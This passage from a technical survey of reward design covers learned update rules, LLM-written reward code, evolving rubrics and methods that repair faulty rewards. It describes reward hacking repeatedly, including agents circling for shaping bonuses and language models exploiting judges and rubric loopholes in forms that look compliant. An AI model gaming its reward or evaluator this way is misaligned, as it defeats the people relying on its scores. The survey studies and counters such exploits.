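| Component | Symbolic formula | Code from the language model |
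|---|---|---|
| LPO drift function | About as good as the network | Worse on the training tasks, best on new tasks |
| Simple optimiser | Poor, with numerical failures on some new tasks | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | Not tried | Not tried |

The language model's code did well on new tasks partly because it stayed close to widely tested algorithms. For OPEN with memory, the best version was nearly the same as Adam, the standard optimiser it started from. The language model's versions also had a learning rate tuned separately for each task, which gave them extra information. The model was o3-mini, from early 2025, and newer models might handle OPEN's long list of inputs better.

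Goldie and colleagues rated readability themselves and did not ask other people to predict how an agent would learn. They rated the networks' readability as bad, the formulas' as medium and that of the language model's code as good. The automatically produced formulas contained many unexplained constants, whereas the language model described each proposal in words. DPO is easier to read than most such formulas because people chose which features of the network to keep.

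Goldie and colleagues ruled out both readable methods for LPG. A formula would have needed more than 380 variables to represent 20 steps of experience, and a language model had no standard algorithm of the same form to start from. Copying LPG into another network of the same size or smaller raised the average score on new games but did not make the rule easier to read, and the same-size copy's results overlapped with the original's. They ran each discovery process only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

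### Exploitation and unfamiliar settings

In LPG and DiscoRL, the task reward is an input to the update rule, and the outer loop evaluates the rule by the task return. The agent has no separate reward to collect, such as the bonus for vacuuming a clean hallway. If the task reward is faulty, a better rule only makes the robot learn to exploit it faster, for example by pushing dirt under the sofa.

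The more distinctive danger is that the rule sets poor targets in situations unlike those it was discovered in. The agent then learns slowly or learns the wrong thing, without exploiting anything. This is easier to notice than reward hacking, because a designer with a sound task reward can train a second agent with a standard algorithm and compare their scores.

For this comparison, Gaspard used the released version of Disco103 and DQN, a 2015 algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. Five agents per method trained on each task for 4 million steps. On the Atari games, the agents received the contents of the console's memory instead of images.

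| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 led on only two of the six tasks, and its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. On Breakout it did barely better than a rule with random weights, although Breakout was among the games used to discover it. The agents were small networks with unusual inputs, and they trained for a fraction of the 200 million steps used in the *Nature* experiments. Disco103 may need longer training or a different learning rate in this setting.

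Gaspard also discovered a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 artificial games whose behaviour and rewards came from random neural networks. On four games of the same kind that were not used for discovery, agents trained with GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It beat the untrained rule on all six tasks in the table, scoring 47 on LunarLander, but never beat DQN. The rule clearly generalised to some extent, but it worked much better on games of the kind it was discovered on. Gaspard used far less computation than DeepMind, and cannot tell whether the weaker results on other tasks arose because the games were too similar to each other or because the training was too short.

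Luo tested how agents cope when a task changes during training by reversing the controls halfway through a run of Catch. When both systems stored the same amount of past experience, DQN agents did slightly better than agents trained with Disco103. Disco103 appeared to recover much better in a test where DQN stored far more, because DQN kept learning from stored moves that no longer worked.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where an agent's partners were also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The two responded differently to adapting partners. Tuning the learning rate and the amount of exploration did not clearly change Disco103's results, and the paper concludes that Disco103's behaviour comes from the rule itself. If DPO had a weakness of this kind, a designer could look for the term responsible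 and change it, whereas fixing Disco103 would probably require running the discovery process again with partners that learn.

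## Reward code written and revised by language models

Most reward designers work by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave this work to GPT-4, a language model that could write code. Its outer loop, like that of population-based training, needs only a score for each trained agent. Population-based training could only adjust the capture-the-flag agents' 13 reward weights, whereas GPT-4 can add, remove or rewrite any term in the reward.

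### Eureka

GPT-4 receives a description of the task in words and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. Each round then has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each returns a total and the separate components that make it up.
2. A new agent trains on each function with PPO.
3. The system scores every agent with the task's own measure, such as whether a robot hand turned an object to the right position.
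4. GPT-4 receives the best function and a report of how each component and the task score changed during training. It then writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so a task could take up to 400 training runs. When the report in step 4 contained only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

In one published example, an early reward for turning an object added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the reward was higher when the hand stayed away. The revision corrects this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer.

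The 29 tasks involved 10 simulated robots, and 20 required two robot hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The PPO settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could select from hundreds of candidate rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward so that one lucky run could not decide the result, but they counted each agent's best score from ten checkpoints, which would hide a policy that collapsed later.

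Ma and colleagues also measured how closely Eureka's rewards correlated with the human ones on the nine single-robot tasks. Most of the rewards that did better than the human ones correlated only weakly with them, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few did much better despite being negatively correlated. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better. But a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that two rewards favour different behaviour, since they may differ mainly by a potential.

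The task score could also miss what people wanted. In one test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting gait was a bit slower than the one from the best automatically generated reward, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### A reward for walking in circles

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that exploited a reward function written by a language model. In a small grid world called DoorKey, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One rule in the reward function added 0.02 whenever the agent moved forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

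The environment normally gives a reward of at most 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent can get as much by circling for 50 steps. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more reward. This is the same problem as in the bicycle example. Someone who thought about how the bonus adds up could have predicted the circling from the code.

Wang and colleagues built a system to catch such flaws. After a trial run of 500 episodes, if the learned reward is high but the success rate is low, the system sends the language model a warning along with the code. On the larger DoorKey grid, the success rate was 2.3% without added reward, 58.3% with the model's first draft and 97.6% after up to three revisions.

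The warnings may not account for most of the improvement, because the revision prompt also listed common mistakes to avoid. With the list but without the warnings, the success rate was 87.6%, and ten runs were too few to establish that the warnings made a difference. When the first draft was also written with this advice, revision made no statistically clear difference in any of six comparisons.

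The warnings could even do harm. On a related task, removing the check for exploitation raised success from 71% to 100%, with three runs per version. An agent often collects some shaping reward before it first reaches the goal, so a gap between reward and success early in training doesn't necessarily mean the reward function is bad.

### Training the model that writes the rewards

Eureka did not train GPT-4 during its search, so GPT-4 could use earlier results only while they remained in its prompt. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DERL, a system that trains the model that proposes the rewards. This model is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the inner learners are somewhat larger language models.

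The proposer does not write free-form code. It combines four ready-made signals, g₁ to g₄, using numbers and arithmetic operators. On tasks with many steps, g₁ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. The agent also labels each action with its purpose, such as planning or exploration, and a simple rule checks whether the action fits the label. The other signals are the average results of this check over the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One reward the proposer found was

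g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3

If an agent succeeds in six steps and the check gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, the signals are 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and the reward is 1.25.

Each outer step works as follows:

1. The proposer writes eight reward programs.
2. Eight inner policies train on 80% of the training tasks, each with a different program as its reward.
3. Each policy attempts the remaining 20%, the validation split. Its success rate v becomes the program's score.
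4. The proposer's update makes programs with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

The update in step 4 estimates

∇J(ψ) = E[ v(φ) ∇ log π_ψ(φ) ]

where φ is a reward program and ψ is the set of the proposer's weights. This is the ordinary policy gradient, with a whole program as the action and the validation score as the return. As in Pappalardo and colleagues' system, the outer loop never differentiates through the inner learner's updates. Both loops use GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average.

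In DERL-base, every inner policy starts from the same untrained model. In DERL-full, each round starts from the best policy of the previous round, so the system finds a sequence of rewards. In both cases, Cheng and colleagues then discard the policies from the search and train a new one on all the training tasks, using the chosen reward or sequence. They test this new policy on tasks not used in the search.

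The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps.

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types | GSM8K | MATH |
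|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 82.6 | 58.8 |
| Average of the four signals | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 86.5 | 55.8 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 | – | – |
| DERL-base | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 87.0 | 60.2 |
| DERL-full | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 | 87.6 | 60.2 |

DERL's largest gains over RLVMR on ALFWorld were on new types of task. On ScienceWorld, DERL-full solved almost every familiar task, but most of its advantage over DERL-base disappeared on new types. The gains in maths were smaller because checking the final answer is already a good reward. Averaging the four signals lowered the MATH score because it rewarded good formatting as much as a correct answer.

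Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the proposer was worthwhile by comparing it with GPT-4o and random search, giving each the same number of inner runs on GSM8K. Over seven outer steps, the average test accuracy of the policies rose from 75.1% to 78.3% with the trained proposer. Accuracy stayed near 77% with GPT-4o, which saw the previous step's programs and scores, and fluctuated without improving under random search. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might make better use of the scores.

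A search that reuses one validation split could find rewards that suit only those tasks. Cheng and colleagues tracked average validation and test scores after each outer step, and the two rose together on ALFWorld, GSM8K and MATH. The results on types of ALFWorld task absent from the validation split are stronger evidence that the rewards generalise. A short formula over four signals also can't encode much detail about particular tasks. But both splits use the same check for success, so neither score would reveal an agent that had learned to pass the check without completing the task.

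### How far people can read the code

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's rewards as "white-box" code, and *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, similarly claims that code promotes interpretability. The programs these systems produce support part of this claim.

For example, DERL found this reward for maths problems:

g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.1(g₃ + g₄)

Here g₁ is 1 if the final answer is correct, g₂ is 1 if the answer is in a box, g₃ is 1 if the steps are numbered, and g₄ is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the output. A wrong final answer scores at most 0.7, while a correct one scores at least 1.1 because it also satisfies g₄. A reader can therefore confirm without training anything that formatting never outweighs correctness, but cannot do the same for LIRPG's reward network.

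Reading the reward code also reveals programs that are bound to fail. One early proposal for ALFWorld could never give a positive reward, and succeeding at the task could only lower the reward. The policy trained with this program completed no validation tasks.

Another program from the same search looks almost as bad. Once simplified, it is

g₁ + 0.2g₂ + 0.6g₃ − 5g₄ − 5

The constant −5 has no effect, because GRPO only compares outputs with each other. But the weight on g₄ means that an agent loses five times as much for well-labelled actions near the end as it gains for success. A successful attempt with perfect labels earns −8.2, while a failed attempt with no correct labels earns −5. The policy still solved 89.8% of the validation tasks, as many as any other in the published list, even though this reward seems likely to produce failure. Perhaps it learned to label its last actions wrongly,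 which does not affect the task itself and leaves success as the main way to raise the reward. Confirming this would require examining the labels experimentally.

The names in the code can mislead as well. Eureka's published example for turning an object includes an "angular velocity penalty", which subtracts

0.2 × exp(−5(v − 0.5))

when the object's speed of rotation v is above 0.5. The penalty is 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so it discourages slow spinning far more than fast spinning. Someone who read only the name would expect the opposite. Someone who read the formula would understand the term, but would still have to guess whether it matters beside the rewards for rotation and closeness.

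A reward written as code is much easier to inspect than one represented by a neural network, and Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting every program before use. Experiments are still necessary, because behaviour also depends on how the reward's terms interact and on what the learner discovers.

### Rubrics that change during training

For tasks such as giving medical advice or writing a story, no program can check whether the answer is good. Developers often use a rubric instead, which is a list of written criteria, each worth some points. A language model judges the answer against the criteria, and the total score is the reward. People can read the criteria, but the reward also depends on how the judge, itself a neural network, applies them.

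A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Under GRPO, a criterion that every sampled answer meets adds the same amount to each, so it no longer affects training. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced only such criteria while training a model to write video scripts. A language model compared the current scripts, looked for a flaw that the remaining criteria missed, and wrote a new criterion that penalised it. The average score on 12 fixed measures of quality rose from 72.0 with fixed rubrics to 75.8, over four training runs. Criteria that rewarded good qualities instead of penalising flaws gave a smaller gain, to 74.0.

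Revising the rubric does not always improve results. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that also revise rubrics, and both scored below the corresponding fixed rubrics. GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, so part of the new method's gain could reflect that model's preferences. However, human readers also preferred the new method's scripts.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the rubric writer together with the policy at every step. The rubric writer received reward for criteria that distinguished between the policy's current answers, covered different qualities, resembled rubrics written in advance, and helped the policy improve its answers. On difficult medical questions, the policy scored 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on fixed rubrics.

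A version without the prepared rubrics still reached 34.0% on these questions, but it fell below the original model on three other benchmarks. On one of them, it satisfied all of an instruction's constraints 34.5% of the time, compared with 47.8% before training. The fixed rubrics caused similar losses, so the moving reward was not the only cause. But the full version avoided most of these losses, which suggests that a moving rubric benefits from an outside reference.

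*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle on the same shortcuts. Ding and colleagues see this risk in their own system, particularly because its policy and evaluator start from the same model. They ran each experiment once and used the same judge for training and evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge would have scored well in both.

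### Exploits over repeated rounds

Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for that kind of exploitation by comparing the judge that supplies the training reward with a stronger model from a different family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that is always slightly too generous would not cause this pattern, because it raises every score by the same amount. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three strong models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel uses the same rubric as the training judge, so comparing their scores can reveal a weak judge but not a missing criterion.

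Some systems look for missing criteria and add them. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to do research with rubrics that evolve during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that DR Tulu keeps adding negative rules for tricks it detects. It is an empirical question whether it will eventually stop finding new tricks.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested rubrics by repeatedly attacking and patching them. An adversary model tried to write an answer that scored higher than an honest one under the rubric, and the system then added criteria to close the loophole. The run covered 540 exploits on 287 tasks. After the first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%), but the exploits' average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 over successive rewrites of a task's rubric. This result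 depends on how strong the adversary was, and a policy trained for a long time might find exploits that the adversary missed.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, and patched each loophole that a model exploited. In five environments, the number of loopholes found kept growing over 100 rounds, although the highest scores mostly came early. Later outputs often used the same trick in a form that looked more compliant. Many patches had addressed the visible form of an exploit but not the underlying mechanism.

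The results may differ partly because the patches changed different things. The first system rewrote the rubric that set the score, but many patches in the second added wording that a model could satisfy and still use the exploit. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so they don't establish how many rounds of patching a real system would need. They do suggest testing a repaired reward with new attacks, because the original exploit may return in another form.

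### What keeps the loops stable, and what it costs

Like the 2009 search, Eureka and DERL-base train a new policy on each candidate reward, so the reward does not change while a policy is learning, and a bad reward cannot damage the next policy.

DERL-full loses part of this protection because it continues from the best policy so far. As in population-based training, a reward could be selected because its policy was lucky rather than because the reward was good. The final training run guards against this by training a new policy on the same sequence of rewards, without selecting among policies along the way.

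The outer loop also needs a measure that the inner learner doesn't train on directly. *R²E* (2026), a newer Eureka-style system, uses its task measure only to choose between rewards and keeps it hidden from the inner learner. The outer loop could still favour a reward that leads to tricks, such as a cleaning robot pushing dirt under the sofa.

Even with fresh inner runs, the search itself can be unstable. A language model that rewrites a whole reward program can lose parts that worked, so *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores useful components separately and can undo a bad change. Rubric edits can also swing back and forth. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this by letting the model that edits the rubric look up its earlier edits and their results.

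Fresh runs take a lot of compute. DERL-base needed between 40 and 128 inner runs per search, plus the final run. On GSM8K, cutting the number of programs per step from eight to four halved the compute without lowering the final score. DERL-full's search used about as much compute as eight complete training runs. Eureka could use up to 400 runs per task because its simulator trained policies up to a thousand times faster than usual. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 50 rewards for a language model on GSM8K and limited each trial to 500 training steps. Shorter trials save compute but bring back the short-horizon bias.

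## Outer loops that correct a faulty reward

An outer loop adjusts a reward according to its results, so it should be able to repair a reward that teaches the wrong behaviour. Most experiments start from a reasonable reward or from none, but in a few, researchers tested this by deliberately starting with a faulty reward and measuring how much of the damage the outer loop undid. The outcome depends heavily on whether the loop uses the true task reward or only people's comparisons of what the agent did.

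### Learning how far to trust a bonus

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, trained agents on the reward

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

BiPaRS learns how much weight to give a hand-written shaping reward for each state and action. A small network sets this weight, z, and the inner loop trains the policy on r + zf, where r is the task reward and f is the shaping reward. The outer loop adjusts z to raise the task reward alone. A weight of 1 leaves the shaping reward as the designer wrote it, 0 switches it off, and a negative weight reverses it.

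BiPaRS comes in three versions. The first differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. The second also carries forward the effects of earlier updates. The third gives the policy the weights as an extra input, so changing a weight directly changes the behaviour.

If the bonus is −0.1 for an action that helps, lowering the bonus's weight makes the action more likely, which raises the task return. The meta-gradient therefore keeps lowering the weight, and once the weight is negative, the penalty becomes a reward.

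The main tests used a cart that had to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful bonus gave 0.1 for each push that reduced the pole's tilt, and a harmful one gave −0.1 for the same pushes. All weights started at 1, so the bonus initially counted in full.

Agents that added the harmful bonus to the task reward performed badly throughout training, as did agents using a method that first converted the bonus into a potential. When the agent could vary the force of its pushes, the two BiPaRS versions that differentiate through updates kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to an agent with no bonus, and the third kept it up for about 130. The average weights had become negative in all three versions.

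Hu and colleagues then used the saved weights to train new policies, which learned faster than the first set and ended up performing better than agents without a bonus. The repaired reward was therefore useful on its own, and the first agents had learned more slowly because the outer loop was still repairing it.

A bonus that is wrong in every state is easy to correct by reversing its sign. In this test, learning was faster with a single weight shared by all states than with the network. The network was needed when the bonus was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for the other. BiPaRS did best in that case, with weights that varied from state to state.

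The correction also appeared in a simulated hopping robot, where the bonus rewarded movements too gentle for good hopping. With the two versions that differentiate through updates, the force in the robot's joints first fell under the bonus's influence, then rose again as the outer loop reduced that influence.

### Judging the reward by where training ends

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, gave the outer loop more freedom. Their method, BARFI, learns the reward

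φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) f(s, a)

The outer loop can reweight both the task reward and the bonus, and add a new term. It also tunes the discount factor, with a penalty on high values. The penalty favours rewards that give prompt feedback, because these guide even a short-sighted agent well.

Like PARL, BARFI avoids tracing the policy's updates one by one. When training has converged, the average policy update Δ is zero. If the reward then changes slightly, the policy's parameters have to move just far enough to make Δ zero again, which gives

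dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂Δ/∂φ)

For example, if Δ = φ − 2θ, training ends at θ = φ/2. The formula gives −(−2)⁻¹ × 1 = ½, which matches the derivative of φ/2 with respect to φ. For a neural network, BARFI approximates the effect of the inverse with the first few terms of a series.

This removes the truncation error only if the inner loop has converged. In practice, BARFI makes a limited number of policy updates between changes to the reward (15 in several experiments). It starts each round from the previous policy so that it begins close to the new point of convergence.

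The table shows average scores on two tasks. In CartPole, another pole-balancing task, the best possible score is 500. The helpful bonus rewarded the agent for copying a well-tuned controller, and the harmful one rewarded it for doing the opposite. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the score is at most 1. The helpful bonus rewarded pushing in the direction of travel, and the partly helpful one rewarded speed.

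| Use of the bonus | CartPole, helpful | CartPole, harmful | MountainCar, helpful | MountainCar, partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI gave up a little when the bonus was good and avoided a disaster when it was bad.

The results for potentials look reversed. In CartPole the bonus depended on the action, which Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. If each good move has a potential of 5 and the discount factor is 0.99, a run of good moves earns 0.99 × 5 − 5, or −0.05, at each step, so the helpful bonus became a penalty and the harmful one became a reward. The speed bonus in MountainCar depends only on the state, so the theorem applies, but the agent still scored zero. Gupta and colleagues prove that a potential leaves the average policy gradient unchanged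 and can make the gradient noisier. The potential could not mislead this agent, but it also didn't help it find a rare reward.

In a grid world, the agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 50 each time it entered the centre. An agent trained on the sum of these rewards learned to circle the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight, φ₃, on the bonus there, and its agent went to the goal. In another version, the bonus was wrong near the start and right near the goal, and BARFI cancelled only the wrong part. φ₃ has one value for each square, so plotting it shows which parts of the bonus the outer loop rejected.

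A small change to the weight may not change the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collected the centre bonus at every second step forever would earn about 2,500, compared with 100 for the goal. The weight would have to fall from 1 to about 0.04 before going to the goal became better. Until then the best policy's task score would not change, so the meta-gradient would be zero. Gupta and colleagues smooth out these jumps by penalising large policy parameters or rewarding randomness, so that the trained policy shifts slightly whenever the reward does.

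BiPaRS and BARFI both need the true task reward to evaluate the policy, so they can correct bad hints about how to do a task but can't fix a mistake in how the task itself is defined.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

When nobody can write down the true reward, people may still be able to compare two attempts and choose the better one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct a hand-written proxy. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction g, so that the agent's reward is the original proxy plus g. It also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round works like this:

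1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. The system records several runs by this agent and several by the reference policy.
3. A person compares each of the agent's runs with each of the reference policy's runs.
4. A neural network learns a new correction from all the comparisons collected so far.

The correction has to make the reward agree with the person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. Many different corrections would do this, so the training objective adds two penalties:

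λ₁ × average of [ g(A)² + g(B)² ] over pairs that the proxy ranked correctly

λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that it ranked wrongly

Here g(A) is the total correction over run A. The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The λ₂ penalty leads the system to fix a wrong ranking by lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising the reward of the better one. This suits a proxy that is too optimistic, one that gives some behaviour too much reward and never too little. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate.

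Suppose the cleaning robot has enough battery for one room, and the reference policy always cleans the attic.

| Choice | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the clean hallway | 0 | 10 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 5 |
| Clean the bedroom | 2 | 6 |
| Clean the kitchen | 3 | 7 |

The robot first vacuums the hallway, but its owner prefers the reference policy, which cleans the attic. PBRR lowers the hallway's reward below 5. The kitchen now has the highest reward, so the robot finds the best choice after one comparison. Without the penalties, the system might instead have raised the attic's reward above 10, and the robot would have copied the reference policy.

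PBRR can also stop too early. If the proxy had given the bedroom 7 and the kitchen 6, the robot would have moved from the hallway to the bedroom. The owner prefers a clean bedroom to a clean attic, and the reward already ranks them in that order, so no comparison would prompt a further correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. They also prove, under assumptions that include error-free comparisons, that once the trained policy stops changing it is at least as good as the reference policy, but a robot that always cleans the bedroom meets that standard too.

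### Four exploitable rewards

They tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which an agent trained on the proxy reliably exploits it.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Visiting a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Autonomous cars block the on-ramp to keep the motorway fast |
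| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low |
| Insulin for diabetes | Gives priority to the cost of treatment | The agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health |

PBRR's agents ended up better than the reference policy on all four tasks. After two rounds of correction, they also performed much better than every rival method except in traffic, where one rival matched them. On the other three tasks, with nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each rival at some point during training. No rival was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of comparisons.

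The rival methods often improved and then got worse as they received more comparisons. One of them learned a reward from scratch, without the proxy. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato grid, its data included many pairs in which the better run visited more tomato squares, so it learned to reward the agent for every step onto a tomato square. The true reward counts only the first visit, when the agent waters the plant. The trained agent stayed on one tomato square and repeatedly collected the learned reward.

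Another competing method also corrected the proxy reward, but it compared the agent's runs only with each other. All the early runs headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones happened to pass more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for the squares those better runs visited, so later agents kept going there and never explored the upper half of the grid.

The reference policy helps because it shows the person behaviour that differs from the agent's latest way of exploiting the reward. It doesn't have to perform well, since the results hardly changed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised policy. The two penalties mattered more. Without them, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on all four tasks, and in the tomato grid its agents copied the reference policy, which visited only three tomatoes.

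The insulin task violates the assumption that the proxy is too optimistic. The best treatments for the patient are expensive, so the proxy gives them too little reward. PBRR still did better than the methods it was compared with. Removing the λ₂ penalty hurt results on this task more than removing the λ₁ penalty did, even though the λ₂ penalty relies on that assumption. PBRR also repaired proxies that were too pessimistic on the other three tasks, although it then needed more comparisons on the tomato grid.

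A program made all the comparisons using the true reward, which is an important limitation of these results. Each round used 361 comparisons in the tomato grid and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Although the pandemic comparisons came from only 158 runs, a person would have had to judge thousands of pairs of long lockdown policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that collecting so many judgements from experts would have been too expensive.

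### What happens when the reward model stays fixed

Language models commonly learn from people's choices through a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. In the simplest version, developers train the reward model once and then train the language model to score highly on it, with no outer loop to correct the reward model's mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a proxy reward model on its choices. As they trained a language model on the proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this stage, at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one.

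For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. R is highest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The best stopping point is therefore only 37% of the way to the point where all the gain has disappeared. To find it, a developer needs the gold score, since the proxy score gives no sign of the turn.

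Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same kind of curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices.

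### Updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model learns from responses written by an early version of the language model, and its predictions may fail on a later version's responses. One remedy is to keep collecting choices and updating the reward model as the language model changes. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, did this at Google DeepMind with Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

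For each prompt in a batch of 64, Gemma wrote 16 responses, and the system picked two of them to be compared. The reward model learned from which of the two was preferred, and Gemma then learned from the updated reward model. To find the most informative pair, the full version of the system had 100 small networks predict the preference and picked the pair on which their predictions differed most. For example, when a prompt asked for the sentiment of a passage, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would have been much more useful than one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which would have taught the reward model almost nothing.

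This system did as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as a conventional one did with 200,000. The conventional system collected all its choices first, then trained a reward model and finally the policy. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate the curves to predict that a million choices would match a billion under the conventional method. The measured tenfold reduction comes from the whole system, including its selection of informative pairs, so updating the reward model accounts for only part of it.

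Updating the reward model was not enough to keep training stable. With earlier methods of this kind, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and developers could return to a model saved beforehand, but both remedies performed worse than the new system.

The solution was a small change to the signal that trains the policy. If the reward model gives response A a probability p of beating response B, the signals are

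p − ½ + ε for A, and ½ − p + ε for B

where ε is a small positive number that the paper calls an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, A gets 0.2 and B gets −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get 0.25 and −0.15. With the nudge, the system no longer collapsed and didn't need a lower learning rate.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain what caused the collapse. It may be that lowering the probability of a poor response raises the probability of everything else the model could write, including text that nobody has compared. The nudge adds a net push towards responses that the model already tends to write, which might counteract this drift. If so, the instability comes from the policy's update rule, and a more accurate reward model would not fix it.

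A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, made the choices and also scored the final responses. The experiment therefore shows that updating can keep a small reward model close to the larger one that supplies its feedback, but it could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the larger model.

### Predicting choices and judging behaviour

PBRR and the DeepMind system adjust the reward until it predicts people's choices, whereas BiPaRS and BARFI adjust it until the policy trained on it earns more task reward. Only BiPaRS and BARFI are bi-level learning in the strict sense, because they evaluate a reward by the behaviour it produces.

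A reward can predict choices well and still train a bad agent. In the tomato grid, a reward for every step onto a tomato square fitted the comparisons because the runs with more such steps had usually watered more plants. It failed only when an agent trained on it and stayed on one square. An outer loop with access to the true reward would have changed the learned reward in response to that agent's low score, however well the learned reward fitted the earlier comparisons.

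Training a reward to predict choices also does not favour including hints that make learning easier. In the 2009 hungry-thirsty grid, for example, if someone compared whole lifetimes by how much the agent ate, their choices would provide no direct evidence for the thirst penalty.

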